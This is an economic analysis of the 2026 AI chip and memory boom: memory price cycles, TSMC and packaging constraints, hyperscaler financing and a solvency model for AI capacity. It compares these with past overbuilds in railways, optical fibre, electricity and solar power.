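### The busts of 2018–19 and 2022–23

Memory prices have fallen steeply after every earlier boom. Patel and colleagues report that prices fell by more than 60 per cent in 1995 and 1996, after Windows had roughly quadrupled the memory in a typical PC and makers had announced about 50 new factories. In 2010, the contract price of one standard product fell 46 per cent within the year. The figures below show how much annual sales fell in the two most recent busts, and the prices that large buyers paid for a standard 8-gigabit DDR4 chip.

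| Bust | Worldwide memory sales | Contract price of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | $158 billion in 2018 to $106 billion in 2019 (down 33%) | $8.19 in September 2018 to $2.81 in December 2019 (down 66%) |
| 2022–23 | $154 billion in 2021 to $92 billion in 2023 (down 40%) | $4.10 in mid-2021 to $1.30 in September 2023 (down 68%) |

The boom of 2017 and 2018 is the closest precedent, because cloud companies drove it by buying servers with much more memory. Memory makers responded with new capacity and better processes, which increased the supply of bits just as the cloud companies slowed their purchases to use up their stocks. Cloud use didn't fall. Amazon's cloud sales grew by 37 per cent in 2019, while memory sales fell by a third, so a forecast of memory sales based on cloud use would have had the direction wrong.

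The later bust followed a surge in orders for PCs and servers during the pandemic. Patel and colleagues report that buyers ordered two or three times what they needed, and chipmakers couldn't tell those orders from real demand. When people stopped buying new laptops, electronics companies used up the chips they had stockpiled instead of ordering more. SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion won in 2023 but earned 83.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

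Patel and colleagues find that earlier booms peaked and began to decline within one or two years, though they expected this one to be larger and last longer. WSTS expects memory sales to rise by about 50 per cent in 2027, to roughly $1.5 trillion. If sales then fell by a third, as they did in 2019, annual revenue would drop by $500 billion, more than twice the memory industry's total sales in 2025.

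### How long the shortage will last

SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 and Samsung through 2028, while Micron expects supply to become even tighter in 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix argues that new factories add fewer bits than they used to, because HBM takes up more of their capacity and each new process is harder to introduce. It also argues that customers are committing further ahead than in the past. It has signed supply agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years, which cover more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Counting volumes still under negotiation, it calls its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" until 2029.

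These agreements are the best reason to expect a milder bust than in 2019. Customers pay deposits, so they can't simply stop buying as Cisco's did. But the agreements set a price range, and a maker could lose a lot of revenue without losing any volume if its prices fell to the bottom of that range. Nearly half of the capacity remains outside the agreements. Makers also have an incentive to forecast a long shortage, because such forecasts encourage customers to sign.

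Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, disagrees about 2027. Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*, reports that the firm expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly that year as DRAM capacity grows and demand patterns change. The firm forecasts growth in memory and total chip sales through 2028 and a possible fall in 2029, when new AI applications may need a different mix of hardware. TheCUBE Research, an American research firm, also considers 2029 the most likely year for a break. It argues that there will be enough memory, chip packaging and powered data centres by then to show how much computing customers want to pay for.

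TrendForce's forecasts lie in between. It expects flash contract prices to fall by up to 5 per cent in the first quarter of 2027. It expects DRAM prices to keep rising, but more slowly, and to fall for the first time in early 2028, or in late 2027 if server purchases weaken and buyers run down their stocks, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026).

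The difference comes from how the market absorbed a cut in Chinese orders. TechPowerUp's *Cuts to Chinese CSP Demand Expecting to Slow Memory Industry Revenue Growth* reports that Chinese cloud companies reduced their 2027 orders for both products because they could not get enough GPUs, and an SSD is little use in a server without accelerators. North American companies quickly took the spare DRAM but not all of the spare flash. Flash makers are also adding supply faster, with bit output set to grow by 25 to 30 per cent in 2027.

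Prices had begun to weaken by the end of November. TrendForce cut its forecast for the fourth-quarter rise in flash contract prices from 15–20 per cent to 8–13 per cent. Spot prices, which traders pay for immediate delivery, fell by 3.2 per cent for a common flash wafer and by less than 1 per cent for DDR4 and DDR5 chips, according to 권 (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*. Spot prices usually turn before contract prices, but one small drop in DRAM prices is weak evidence of a turn. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip still cost $42.71, more than 30 times the contract price at the bottom of the last downturn, partly because makers had decided to phase out this older type.

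Most of the growth in DRAM sales forecast for 2027 requires no further increase in prices. Suppose prices rose by 28 per cent in both the second and third quarters of 2026, as SK Hynix's did, and by 12.5 per cent in the fourth. Fourth-quarter prices would then be 28 per cent above the average for the year. If they stayed there throughout 2027 and the number of bits sold grew by 25 per cent, DRAM sales would rise by 60 per cent, close to the 69 per cent that TrendForce forecasts. With the same growth in bits, sales would be flat if prices averaged about 37 per cent below their late-2026 level. Prices fell by roughly two thirds in each of the last two busts, but over more than a year, so a downturn that began in late 2027 would mostly affect sales in 2028.

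## Limits on supply and finance

Memory was only one of the shortages facing buyers of AI chips in 2026. In a shortage, sales are limited by how many chips factories can make, so a curve fitted to past sales mostly tracks production capacity rather than demand. The table below compares a case in which demand keeps doubling with one in which it levels off.

| Year | Chips that makers can produce | Demand that keeps doubling | Demand that levels off | Sales in either case |
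|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 140 | 200 | 180 | 140 |
| 3 | 200 | 400 | 240 | 200 |
| 4 | 280 | 800 | 280 | 280 |

Sales are identical in the two cases for four years. If makers can produce 390 chips in the fifth year, when demand is 1,600 in the first case and 300 in the second, sales are 390 and 300. But if buyers keep their unfilled orders open, 80 orders carry over into the fifth year in the second case, and its sales rise to 380, close to the 390 in the first.

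Prices supply some of the missing information, but only where sellers let them rise. Memory makers did, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the leading accelerators for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others, mostly held prices down. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price increase (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC instead decides how many wafers each customer gets. It expects its revenue to grow by about 44 per cent in 2026, while WSTS expects memory sales to more than quadruple. Most of that gap comes from pricing, so it doesn't show which product is scarcer.

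The total of customers' requests isn't a reliable measure of demand either. Wei said he believed every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because they all plan aggressively.

### How quickly supply can grow

An AI server needs wafers, packaging, memory and electricity, and the scarcest of them limits how many servers can run.

| What is short | Time needed to add more |
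|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | Two to three years for a new factory, five to seven for a new manufacturing process |
| Advanced packaging | Several years for TSMC's new plants, less where other firms have room |
| Lithography machines | Six to twelve months to build and deliver one |
| Memory | Six to nine months from installing equipment to selling chips, once the building exists |
| Power for data centres | Five to six years, by one cloud company's account |

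The times for wafers and power come from TSMC's calls with analysts, and those for lithography and memory come from Franklin Templeton, a fund manager that invests in chip companies.

In 2026, the wafers in shortest supply are those for TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which packs transistors more densely than the process behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon moved accelerators to the 3-nanometre process at about the same time. Chiam, Xie and Wang estimated in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (March 2026) that AI would take just under 60 per cent of the process's output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. They think TSMC reacted late, because the AI boom began in late 2022 but the company's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

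A chip factory takes years to build, so TSMC's output in 2026 mostly depends on what it decided to build in 2023 and 2024. Wei said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that TSMC's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to output that year and a little in 2027, with most of the increase coming in 2028 and 2029. TSMC has since raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion.

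TSMC can still get more output from its existing factories. It converts older production lines and moves some steps to less busy plants. Some wafers meant for phones could also go to AI chips, because higher memory prices are hurting phone sales. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for phones in 2026 to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin accelerators, if there were enough memory and packaging for them. In April, TSMC expected its 2026 revenue to grow by more than 30 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan, and by October it expected 44 per cent. Higher prices and a shift towards more expensive products may explain part of that increase, but a forecaster who treated 2026 supply as fixed would have underestimated it.

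The new factories will open whether or not demand is still growing. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, Wei said nearly 20 were under construction. TSMC plans to start volume production at 3-nanometre factories in Taiwan in the first half of both 2027 and 2028, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and in Japan in 2028. It also expects to more than double its capacity for the next process, 2-nanometre, in 2027.

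Packaging joins the accelerator and its HBM on a shared base. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought the packaging shortage was easing, since TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafers could fill. In July, Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting the growth of TSMC's customers. Both could be right if wafer output grew faster than TSMC had planned. A packaging shortage is easier to work around than a wafer shortage because customers can send the work elsewhere. Amazon and Google already use Intel's alternative for some chips, and *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) describes specialist packaging firms adding capacity.

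Every new factory also needs equipment, above all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that project the finest circuit patterns onto wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it announced in July that it would expand its capacity for 2028. In October, TSMC described equipment supply as tight but said it had prepared with its suppliers well in advance.

Equipment sales are an early sign of which chips will become plentiful. SEMI's (2026) forecast implies that annual sales of DRAM equipment will double between 2025 and 2028, to $56.9 billion, and that sales of flash equipment will nearly double. It implies only 1.6-fold growth in equipment sales for logic chips, which include accelerators. Some of the memory equipment will upgrade existing lines or make HBM, but the difference suggests that a glut is more likely in memory than in accelerators.

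Evidence conflicts on whether electric power is limiting the use of AI chips. In January, Wei said TSMC's wafers were the bottleneck and the United States still had abundant power. A cloud company had told him it began arranging its power supply five or six years earlier. In July he said TSMC was checking data-centre sites to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. Yet Amazon was soon storing Nvidia racks in warehouses because some sites lacked electricity. National power figures are a poor guide to when chips will start running, because a country can have enough power in total while some data centres wait for a connection. Franklin Templeton expects the next shortage to be in the chips that regulate power inside servers, for which some buyers already pay 5 to 20 per cent more.

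### How the largest buyers pay

Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totalled about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total of up to $740 billion would be 80 per cent more than in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extends the trend since 2023 and projects that hyperscalers will spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

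The five largest technology companies now spend more cash than their operations generate, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). Meta's free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending, turned negative in the third quarter, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026).

In the third quarter, Alphabet's capital spending of $51.4 billion exceeded the $42.3 billion in cash from its operations, leaving free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. It still reported a profit of $26.2 billion because companies spread the cost of chips over several years in their accounts. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet raised $12.4 billion by selling shares and $28.7 billion by selling notes, a form of debt. *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (凤凰网, 2026)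 reports that Alphabet's long-term debt was nearly six times as high as a year earlier and that the company expects capital spending of more than $300 billion in 2027.

If Alphabet's operating cash flow grew by 25 per cent from its third-quarter pace, as its revenue did over the past year, the company would generate about $210 billion in 2027 and need at least $90 billion from investors. That is feasible, since it raised $41 billion in a single quarter. If investors refused, it could still spend about as much as in 2026, but forecasts that assume a 50 per cent increase would be far too high. Oracle and the smaller cloud companies have less cash and would probably have to cut more.

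Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in October. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. Long leases are hard to leave, so a company that ran short of cash would probably cut its server orders first, as Amazon says it can.

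### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the money for chips comes from the companies that sell them. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer spends it on computing from a cloud company, which uses it to buy chips from the chip maker. Chip sales rise by $10 billion before any outside customer has paid. If the developer later earns the money from its users, the investment amounts to ordinary supplier credit. If it doesn't, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

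Matsuoka cites estimates of more than $800 billion in circular arrangements, many of them centred on OpenAI. He warns that some of the commitments in that total are much more legally binding than others.

| Arrangement | Reported amount | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's order backlog | $523 billion | Audited figure, includes other customers besides OpenAI |
| OpenAI's computing contract with Oracle | $300 billion over five years | Reported contract, terms undisclosed |
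| OpenAI and AMD | $90 billion | Announced agreement |
| OpenAI and Amazon | $38 billion | Announced agreement |
| Stargate, a data-centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and others | $500 billion | Announced ambition |
| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | $100 billion | Letter of intent, stalled in February |

The rows probably overlap, since Oracle's contract with OpenAI may be counted in both Oracle's backlog and Stargate. By one widely reported count, OpenAI's commitments total $1.15 trillion. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and at that rate the commitments would take 23 years to spend. Unless OpenAI grows enormously, much of the total will go unspent.

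Circular finance is unlikely to explain most of Nvidia's sales. Even the full $100 billion investment would have been less than one quarter of its current revenue. The greater danger is that one company's shortfall would spread to others. If OpenAI's income fell short, Oracle could struggle to make payments on the debt it took on to serve OpenAI, and would buy fewer chips. Nvidia would lose orders, and its stakes in customers would lose value. Memory makers would open new factories as demand shrank. TSMC says it has not invested in its customers' customers, which limits its exposure to the first losses but not to the later fall in orders.

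### The share sell-off of autumn 2026

Investors became warier while sales were still rising. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 13 per cent the day after its results, erasing more than $500 billion in market value (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow*, 2026). Its cloud revenue had just doubled (Gerut, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, 2026), so weak demand for computing didn't cause the fall. Reuters reported in November that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI, what it would earn and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

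Falling share prices can reduce chip orders as well as predict them. After a 13 per cent fall, a company has to sell 15 per cent more shares to raise the same amount. This matters little to a company that pays for chips from its own cash flow, but by late 2026 the largest chip buyers had started to depend on outside funding.

### Matsuoka's solvency model

Lenders and shareholders need to know whether customers will use enough of the new capacity to pay for it. Matsuoka's estimate rests on three quantities. By his reading of announced plans, capacity will grow by 45 per cent in 2027, 40 per cent in 2028 and 30 per cent in 2029, or about 2.6 times in total. He measures capacity by how much data the chips can read from memory. He also assumes that each token will need 30 per cent less reading every year. If token use is multiplied by g each year, this formula reproduces his results:

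- share of capacity in use in 2029 = (g × 0.7)³ ÷ 2.64

Matsuoka treats the buildout as solvent if at least 90 per cent of capacity is in use, which requires token use to multiply by about 1.9 each year. He rounds this to a doubling in each of four consecutive years, though the formula has only three annual steps, from 2026 to 2029. The table shows how the result changes if efficiency improves faster or slower. Figures above 100 per cent mean a shortage.

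| Annual growth in tokens | Efficiency gain of 15% a year | 30% a year | 45% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 79% in use | 44% | 21% |
| 2 times | 186% | 104% | 50% |
| 2.5 times | 364% | 203% | 99% |
| Growth needed for 90% | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 2.4 times |

Goldman Sachs's forecast of token use to 2030 implies growth of about 2.2 times a year, only slightly above the middle threshold.

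The model assumes that demand and capacity were in balance in 2026. If a fifth more demand had gone unmet that year, the required growth would fall to 1.8 times. The model also fixes capacity at announced plans, although companies would cancel projects in a slump and add them in a boom. Matsuoka accepts this and uses the fixed plans to show the direction of the pressure.

Matsuoka calls the efficiency gain his most important assumption, but his capacity figure may matter more, and it looks low. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing power was growing 3.4-fold a year. If it grew that fast in 2026 and by only 45 per cent in 2027, companies would add about a third less capacity in 2027 than in 2026, even though their spending would rise by about 30 per cent on Epoch AI's trend. Higher memory prices could explain part of the gap. If capacity instead doubled each year until 2029, token use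 would have to grow 2.8-fold a year to pay for it.

Owners of busy chips can also lose money if tokens sell too cheaply. Matsuoka estimates that premium models, which cost far more per token than good-enough ones, will handle 10 to 20 per cent of tokens. If premium prices hold, owners of chips bought at peak prices in 2026 need that share to be 31 per cent to break even. If premium prices fall along with cheap ones and memory stays scarce, the break-even share is 21 to 38 per cent for chips bought in 2028 and 2029. For chips bought in 2027, it is 8 to 11 per cent in every case he considers.

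### Scenarios and the optimists' reply

Matsuoka combines these results into five scenarios for the years to 2030.

| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating landlords | 25% | Token growth stays near the threshold, and owners of older chips that they have already paid off set prices that newcomers can't match |
| Jevons absorption | 20% | Tokens grow at least 2.5 times a year and all the capacity pays for itself |
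| Value moves to systems | 18% | Premium prices hold, but the profit goes to firms that combine models into products |
| Crash | 25% | Tokens grow less than 1.7 times a year, or premium prices collapse, and a memory glut follows |
| Geopolitical split | 12% | Export controls divide the market between Western and Chinese models |

These probabilities are his own judgement, and he revised them five times. He first gave the crash a probability of 15 per cent, then raised it to 30, partly because his estimate of underlying token demand was low. He cut it to 25 after reviewers pointed out that he had only weeks of evidence for a slowdown. He credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with some of the comments that led him to moderate the figures. He also says that the geopolitical split could happen alongside other scenarios, so the five are not mutually exclusive.

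Optimists reply that token use has been growing much faster than the model requires. In the third quarter of 2026, traffic through Google's API was growing about 3.8-fold a year, twice Matsuoka's threshold. If efficiency gains slow, as he thinks they may, the threshold falls to 1.6. He also expects steady demand from scientific and industrial research, whose budgets don't depend on how many tokens office workers use. However, the fast growth has to last until 2029, and Matsuoka points out that rapid growth in demand, unlike efficiency gains, is not permanent.

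Franklin Templeton argues that HBM makes a glut less likely, because it uses so many wafers that makers can't expand output quickly. This argument holds only while HBM demand lasts. If that demand fell, makers could switch those wafers to ordinary DRAM and get far more bits from them, which would deepen a glut.

Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but he told analysts he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then. If it dipped while TSMC's new factories were opening, the company's customers could have trouble financing their purchases.

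### Policy limits

Governments can also change how many chips companies buy. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A shortage of accelerators had already reduced Chinese memory orders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November that the government be able to block risky training runs and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei's proposals would mainly slow demand for training and research chips, and developers could serve customers with some of those chips instead of buying new ones.

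## Past buildouts that overshot, saturated or were underestimated

Railway promoters, telephone carriers and electric utilities also had to build years before they knew how much their customers would use. Historians and economists have compared many of their surviving forecasts with what happened.

### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway in 1845, and its best lines paid shareholders 10 per cent a year. Between 1844 and 1846 Parliament, which had to approve every new line, authorised about 8,000 more miles.

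Railway promoters had to give Parliament a traffic forecast for each line, and they hired specialists called traffic takers to make it. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reconstructs their method. They counted the stagecoaches on the road for two weeks, assumed a standard load for each coach and doubled the number of passengers, because they expected a railway to attract new ones. They usually assumed a fare of two pence a mile. They forecast that traffic would jump to the new level soon after the line opened and stay there.

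This had worked well in the 1830s, partly by luck. In the first half of 1843 the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway carried 50 per cent more passengers than forecast, but the average trip was 20 per cent shorter and the fare per mile 35 per cent lower, so passenger revenue was about a fifth below the forecast (1.5 × 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.78). Growth then closed most of the gap, and total revenue for 1844–45 came within 7 per cent of the forecast. The public noticed the crowded trains but not the short trips and low fares, and concluded that railway traffic always beat the forecasts.

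Investors in the 1840s therefore treated the traffic takers' figures as a minimum. Odlyzko infers how much revenue they must have been hoping for. Promoters talked of having about £400 million invested by the end of 1850. A 10 per cent return on that is £40 million a year, so if running costs took a third of revenue, the railways needed revenue of £60 million. Their revenue in 1845 was £6 million. No investor seems to have published the £60 million figure as a prediction.

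| Year | Miles open | Revenue | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,441 | £6.1 million | £2,499 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | £9.8 million | £1,833 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £12.7 million | £1,918 |
| 1852 | 7,336 | £15.0 million | £2,045 |
| 1856 | 8,707 | £22.0 million | £2,527 |

Revenue rose every year but by far too little, and revenue per mile took eleven years to regain its 1845 level.

A simple calculation could have warned railway investors. The government taxed stagecoaches by capacity, and a well-known book used the tax records to estimate that coach passengers travelled 358 million miles in 1834. If railways replaced every coach, doubled the traffic and charged two pence a mile, they would earn about £6 million a year from passengers. In 1850 they earned £6.5 million from passengers and about as much again from freight. This ceiling came from outside the railway data, as Hubbert's estimate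 of American oil did. It gave a good forecast for five years, but passenger revenue had doubled by 1860, and total railway revenue reached £109 million in 1905, far above the £60 million that investors had needed half a century earlier.

The forecasts were also too high in total. The traffic takers' figures implied that all the authorised lines together would bring the industry at least £25 million a year by 1850. Actual revenue was about half that, although only half of the authorised miles had opened by then. Odlyzko thinks competition between lines was probably the main reason the forecasts of the 1840s were too high. The promoters of a line to Harrogate, for example, expected £20,000 a year, but three lines ended up serving the town and theirs earned £10,557. Forecasters who add up the plans of rival AI companies can make the same mistake, because the companies may all be counting on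 the same customers.

The latest investments earned the lowest returns. On the York and North Midland Railway, lines that Parliament authorised before 1845 returned 7.65 per cent, those authorised in 1845 returned 4.15 per cent, and those authorised in 1846 returned 0.07 per cent. The company's shares, which had once traded at £120, were worth £20 by late 1849.

An index of railway shares fell by 66 per cent between August 1845 and April 1850, according to *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012). The paper also found that merchants pledged 31 per cent of the capital for the new companies, while women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors of the time, pledged 1.2 per cent. Businesspeople tended to choose projects with higher returns than inexperienced investors did. Railway directors and promoters did no better than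 other experienced investors, despite their inside knowledge.

### Optical fibre, 1996–2002

In April 1998 a US Commerce Department paper repeated an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers, that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, as Odlyzko (2010) recalled in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers. At that pace, traffic would grow 12.5-fold a year. It had grown about that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996. Before and after, it roughly doubled each year, according to *Internet growth*, which Odlyzko wrote at AT&T near the end of the boom.

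He also showed that anyone could have rejected the popular version of the claim, that traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic would have grown 17 million-fold from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. Each of the world's 500 million internet users would have had to average about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most of them had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

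Carriers made the error worse by applying the internet's supposed growth rate to their whole networks, although the internet used only a tenth of American long-distance capacity at the end of 1997.

| Traffic | Share of capacity, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private business networks | 45% | 40% | 173 |
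| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Total demand grew about fourfold in four years, whereas doubling every 100 days would have multiplied it by about 25,000. Over the same period, carriers increased the length of fibre in the ground about fivefold, and new equipment that sent many colours of light down each fibre raised its capacity about a hundredfold, so potential capacity rose about 500-fold. Even if demand had grown 50-fold, the fibre in place at the start could have carried it with the new equipment.

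Estimates of how much fibre lay idle varied. Deseret News ran the headline *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* in June 2001. The investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that less than 9 per cent of fibre worldwide was in use, according to Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). TeleChoice, a consultancy, found that carriers had lit 22 per cent of the fibres on 22 American routes, or about 150 of the average 690 on each, according to Channel Futures (2001).

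Defenders of the industry pointed out that idle fibre isn't always wasted. Once a carrier has dug a trench, extra fibre costs little and saves digging up the street again. The fibre itself is only a small part of the cost, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. TeleChoice therefore measured demand against the fibre that carriers had already equipped with lasers. On that basis, TeleChoice and a carrier claimed that more than 63 per cent of routes between major American cities were at or near capacity, according to *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001).

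Rents on long-distance routes fell by an average of 70 per cent in two years, according to Light Reading. A line between Los Angeles and New York that had cost $1.8 million a year in early 2000 cost $200,000 two years later. Prices would not have fallen so far if most routes had been full.

Traffic didn't surge in response to new capacity either. Odlyzko studied the link between Swiss universities and the United States, which was badly congested when its operator tripled its capacity in late 1998. Traffic rose briefly, then returned to its usual growth rate of about 88 per cent a year. Congestion had been holding back very little demand, so a queue for AI chips doesn't necessarily mean that there is much more unmet demand.

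Equipment makers and lenders took the losses. JDS Uniphase, which made network components, lost $56 billion in a year, and Corning, the largest maker of fibre, idled plants and laid off 12,000 workers. Telecom companies owed $650 billion during the shakeout, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*. Some of the spare fibre never became useful because better fibre came on the market. In at least some cases, carriers pulled the newer fibre through pipes they had left empty during the boom, Odlyzko says in another mailing-list message, *Dave Taht's question about all the redundant fiber that*.

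### American electricity after 1973

American electricity sales had grown by about 7 per cent a year for decades, doubling every ten years. Utilities assumed this growth would continue because that assumption had always worked, and a large power station could take ten years to build. After the 1973 oil shock, growth fell to about 2.3 per cent a year.

| | Electricity sales, billion kilowatt-hours |
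|---|---|
| Actual, 1973 | 1,713 |
| Forecast for 1983 at 7 per cent a year | 3,370 |
| Actual, 1983 | 2,151 |

The forecast of 3,370 billion kilowatt-hours was 57 per cent too high, and Americans didn't buy that much electricity in a year until 2000. The forecast increase was 3.8 times the actual one (1,657 billion kilowatt-hours against 438 billion). New power stations have to cover the increase, so a moderate error in forecast sales became a much larger error in construction. The same arithmetic applies to orders for AI chips.

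Utilities were slow to learn from the error. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, published demand forecasts every year from 1974. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) showed that they were too high and that NERC cut the growth rate every year. On a chart, the successive forecasts spread out like a fan above actual demand. According to NREL, the US government's renewable-energy laboratory, some forecasters in the late 1970s still expected demand to grow by about 6 per cent a year for the next decade, but sales grew by 2.6 per cent a year in the 1980s.

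Electricity demand fell short of forecasts partly because the economy grew more slowly than the industry had expected, but rising prices also contributed. According to National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a study of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, utilities either expected high electricity prices to be temporary or underestimated how much customers would cut back. Household electricity prices rose by about a quarter after inflation in the ten years to 1983. Part of the increase paid for new power stations, and the higher prices discouraged the demand that was supposed to justify building them. The same feedback could occur in AI if expensive memory raised the price of tokens.

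Utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear reactors, including every one they had ordered after 1973. In 1983 the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two reactors it had abandoned. Regulators often let utilities add part of the cost of other cancelled plants to customers' electricity bills, but AI companies have no captive customers who would have to share their losses.

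### Smartphones after 2016

In the early 1980s the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T that the United States would have 800,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The country had more than 100 million that year, as Odlyzko notes in his railway study.

By 2017 smartphone forecasts were too high instead of too low. The research firm IDC expected annual sales to rise from about 1.47 billion to 1.7 billion by 2021, but only about 1.35 billion were sold that year. The number of owners kept growing, but they kept each phone for longer. If 4 billion phones are in use and owners replace them every 2.7 years, makers sell about 1.5 billion a year. If the same owners wait 3.4 years, makers sell about 1.2 billion, a fifth fewer. Even a perfect forecast of adoption would have missed the fall in sales, because it came from slower replacement.

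Chip content per phone kept rising. The standard iPhone is only one model and an expensive one, but its specifications show the direction.

| Year | Smartphones sold worldwide | DRAM in the standard iPhone | Transistors in its main chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.47 billion | 2 GB | 3.3 billion |
| 2019 | 1.37 billion | 4 GB | 8.5 billion |
| 2023 | 1.17 billion | 6 GB | 16 billion |

If the DRAM in every phone had grown as fast as the iPhone's, the total DRAM in new phones would have grown 2.4-fold between 2016 and 2023, even though makers sold 20 per cent fewer phones. This is the best precedent for the hope that chip demand from AI can keep growing after the number of users levels off.

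The precedent supports only modest growth, however. Memory per iPhone rose by about 17 per cent a year, while tokens per AI user have been growing at least threefold a year. Limits on a phone's size, battery and price kept its memory growth steady. AI use per person has no comparable physical limit, and budgets have only begun to restrain it. Phone buyers also paid for the extra memory with each new phone, whereas many AI users pay a flat subscription or nothing, so higher use doesn't automatically bring in money for more chips.

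### Solar power

Forecasts of solar power, by contrast, were too low. Astral Codex Ten shows a chart by the Dutch energy researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive forecasts from the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual *World Energy Outlook* with actual solar installations worldwide. Each year the agency expected installations to stay roughly level or fall slightly from the latest figure, and each year they rose well above the forecast.

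The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook 2009 forecast that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030. The world passed that total in 2016, fourteen years early. Meeting the forecast would have taken only about 10 gigawatts of new panels a year, but installers added about 75 gigawatts in 2016 and more than 500 in 2024.

The IEA responds that its main scenarios show what would follow from policies governments have already adopted, and are not predictions. Governments kept adopting stronger policies, and German and Chinese subsidies paid for much of the early growth. That explains part of the gap, but not why the errors lasted for more than a decade after the pattern was obvious.

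A more basic reason is that the cost of solar panels depends on how many the industry has made. Each doubling of total production has cut the price by about a fifth or more, as makers built larger factories and wasted less material. A forecaster who expects few installations therefore also expects panels to stay expensive, which seems to justify the low forecast. Both assumptions were wrong. Panel prices fell by about 90 per cent in the decade to 2020, and buyers found uses for solar power that had not been worthwhile at the old price.

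Growth was less smooth than a single exponential. Installations were nearly flat in 2012, after Germany cut its support, and again in 2018, after China cut its own. A forecaster who fitted a sigmoid in either year would have placed the inflection point near the latest data and soon been wrong.

Even so, correct forecasts would not have made investors rich, because manufacturing capacity grew faster than sales, and makers that had borrowed to build factories couldn't survive the falling prices. Q-Cells of Germany and Suntech of China had each been the world's largest manufacturer in its field. Q-Cells filed for insolvency in 2012 and Suntech's main subsidiary in 2013, while worldwide solar capacity was growing by more than a third a year. Optimists about AI often cite solar power as the case where sceptics were wrong. They are right about use, but for chip makers solar is also an example of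 suppliers failing while demand boomed.

### What the overshoots had in common

In the three overshoots, customers used more each year while the companies supplying new capacity lost most of their business.

| Buildout | Use | Purchases of new capacity |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847–1850 | Revenue up 51% | Construction spending down 70% |
| Optical networks, 2000–2002 | US internet traffic up about fourfold | Sales of Nortel, a large equipment maker, down 65% |
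| US electricity, 1973–1979 | Sales up about 20% | Reactor orders down from about 40 a year to none |

Chip makers are in the position of the firms in the right-hand column, so growth in AI use alone wouldn't protect them.
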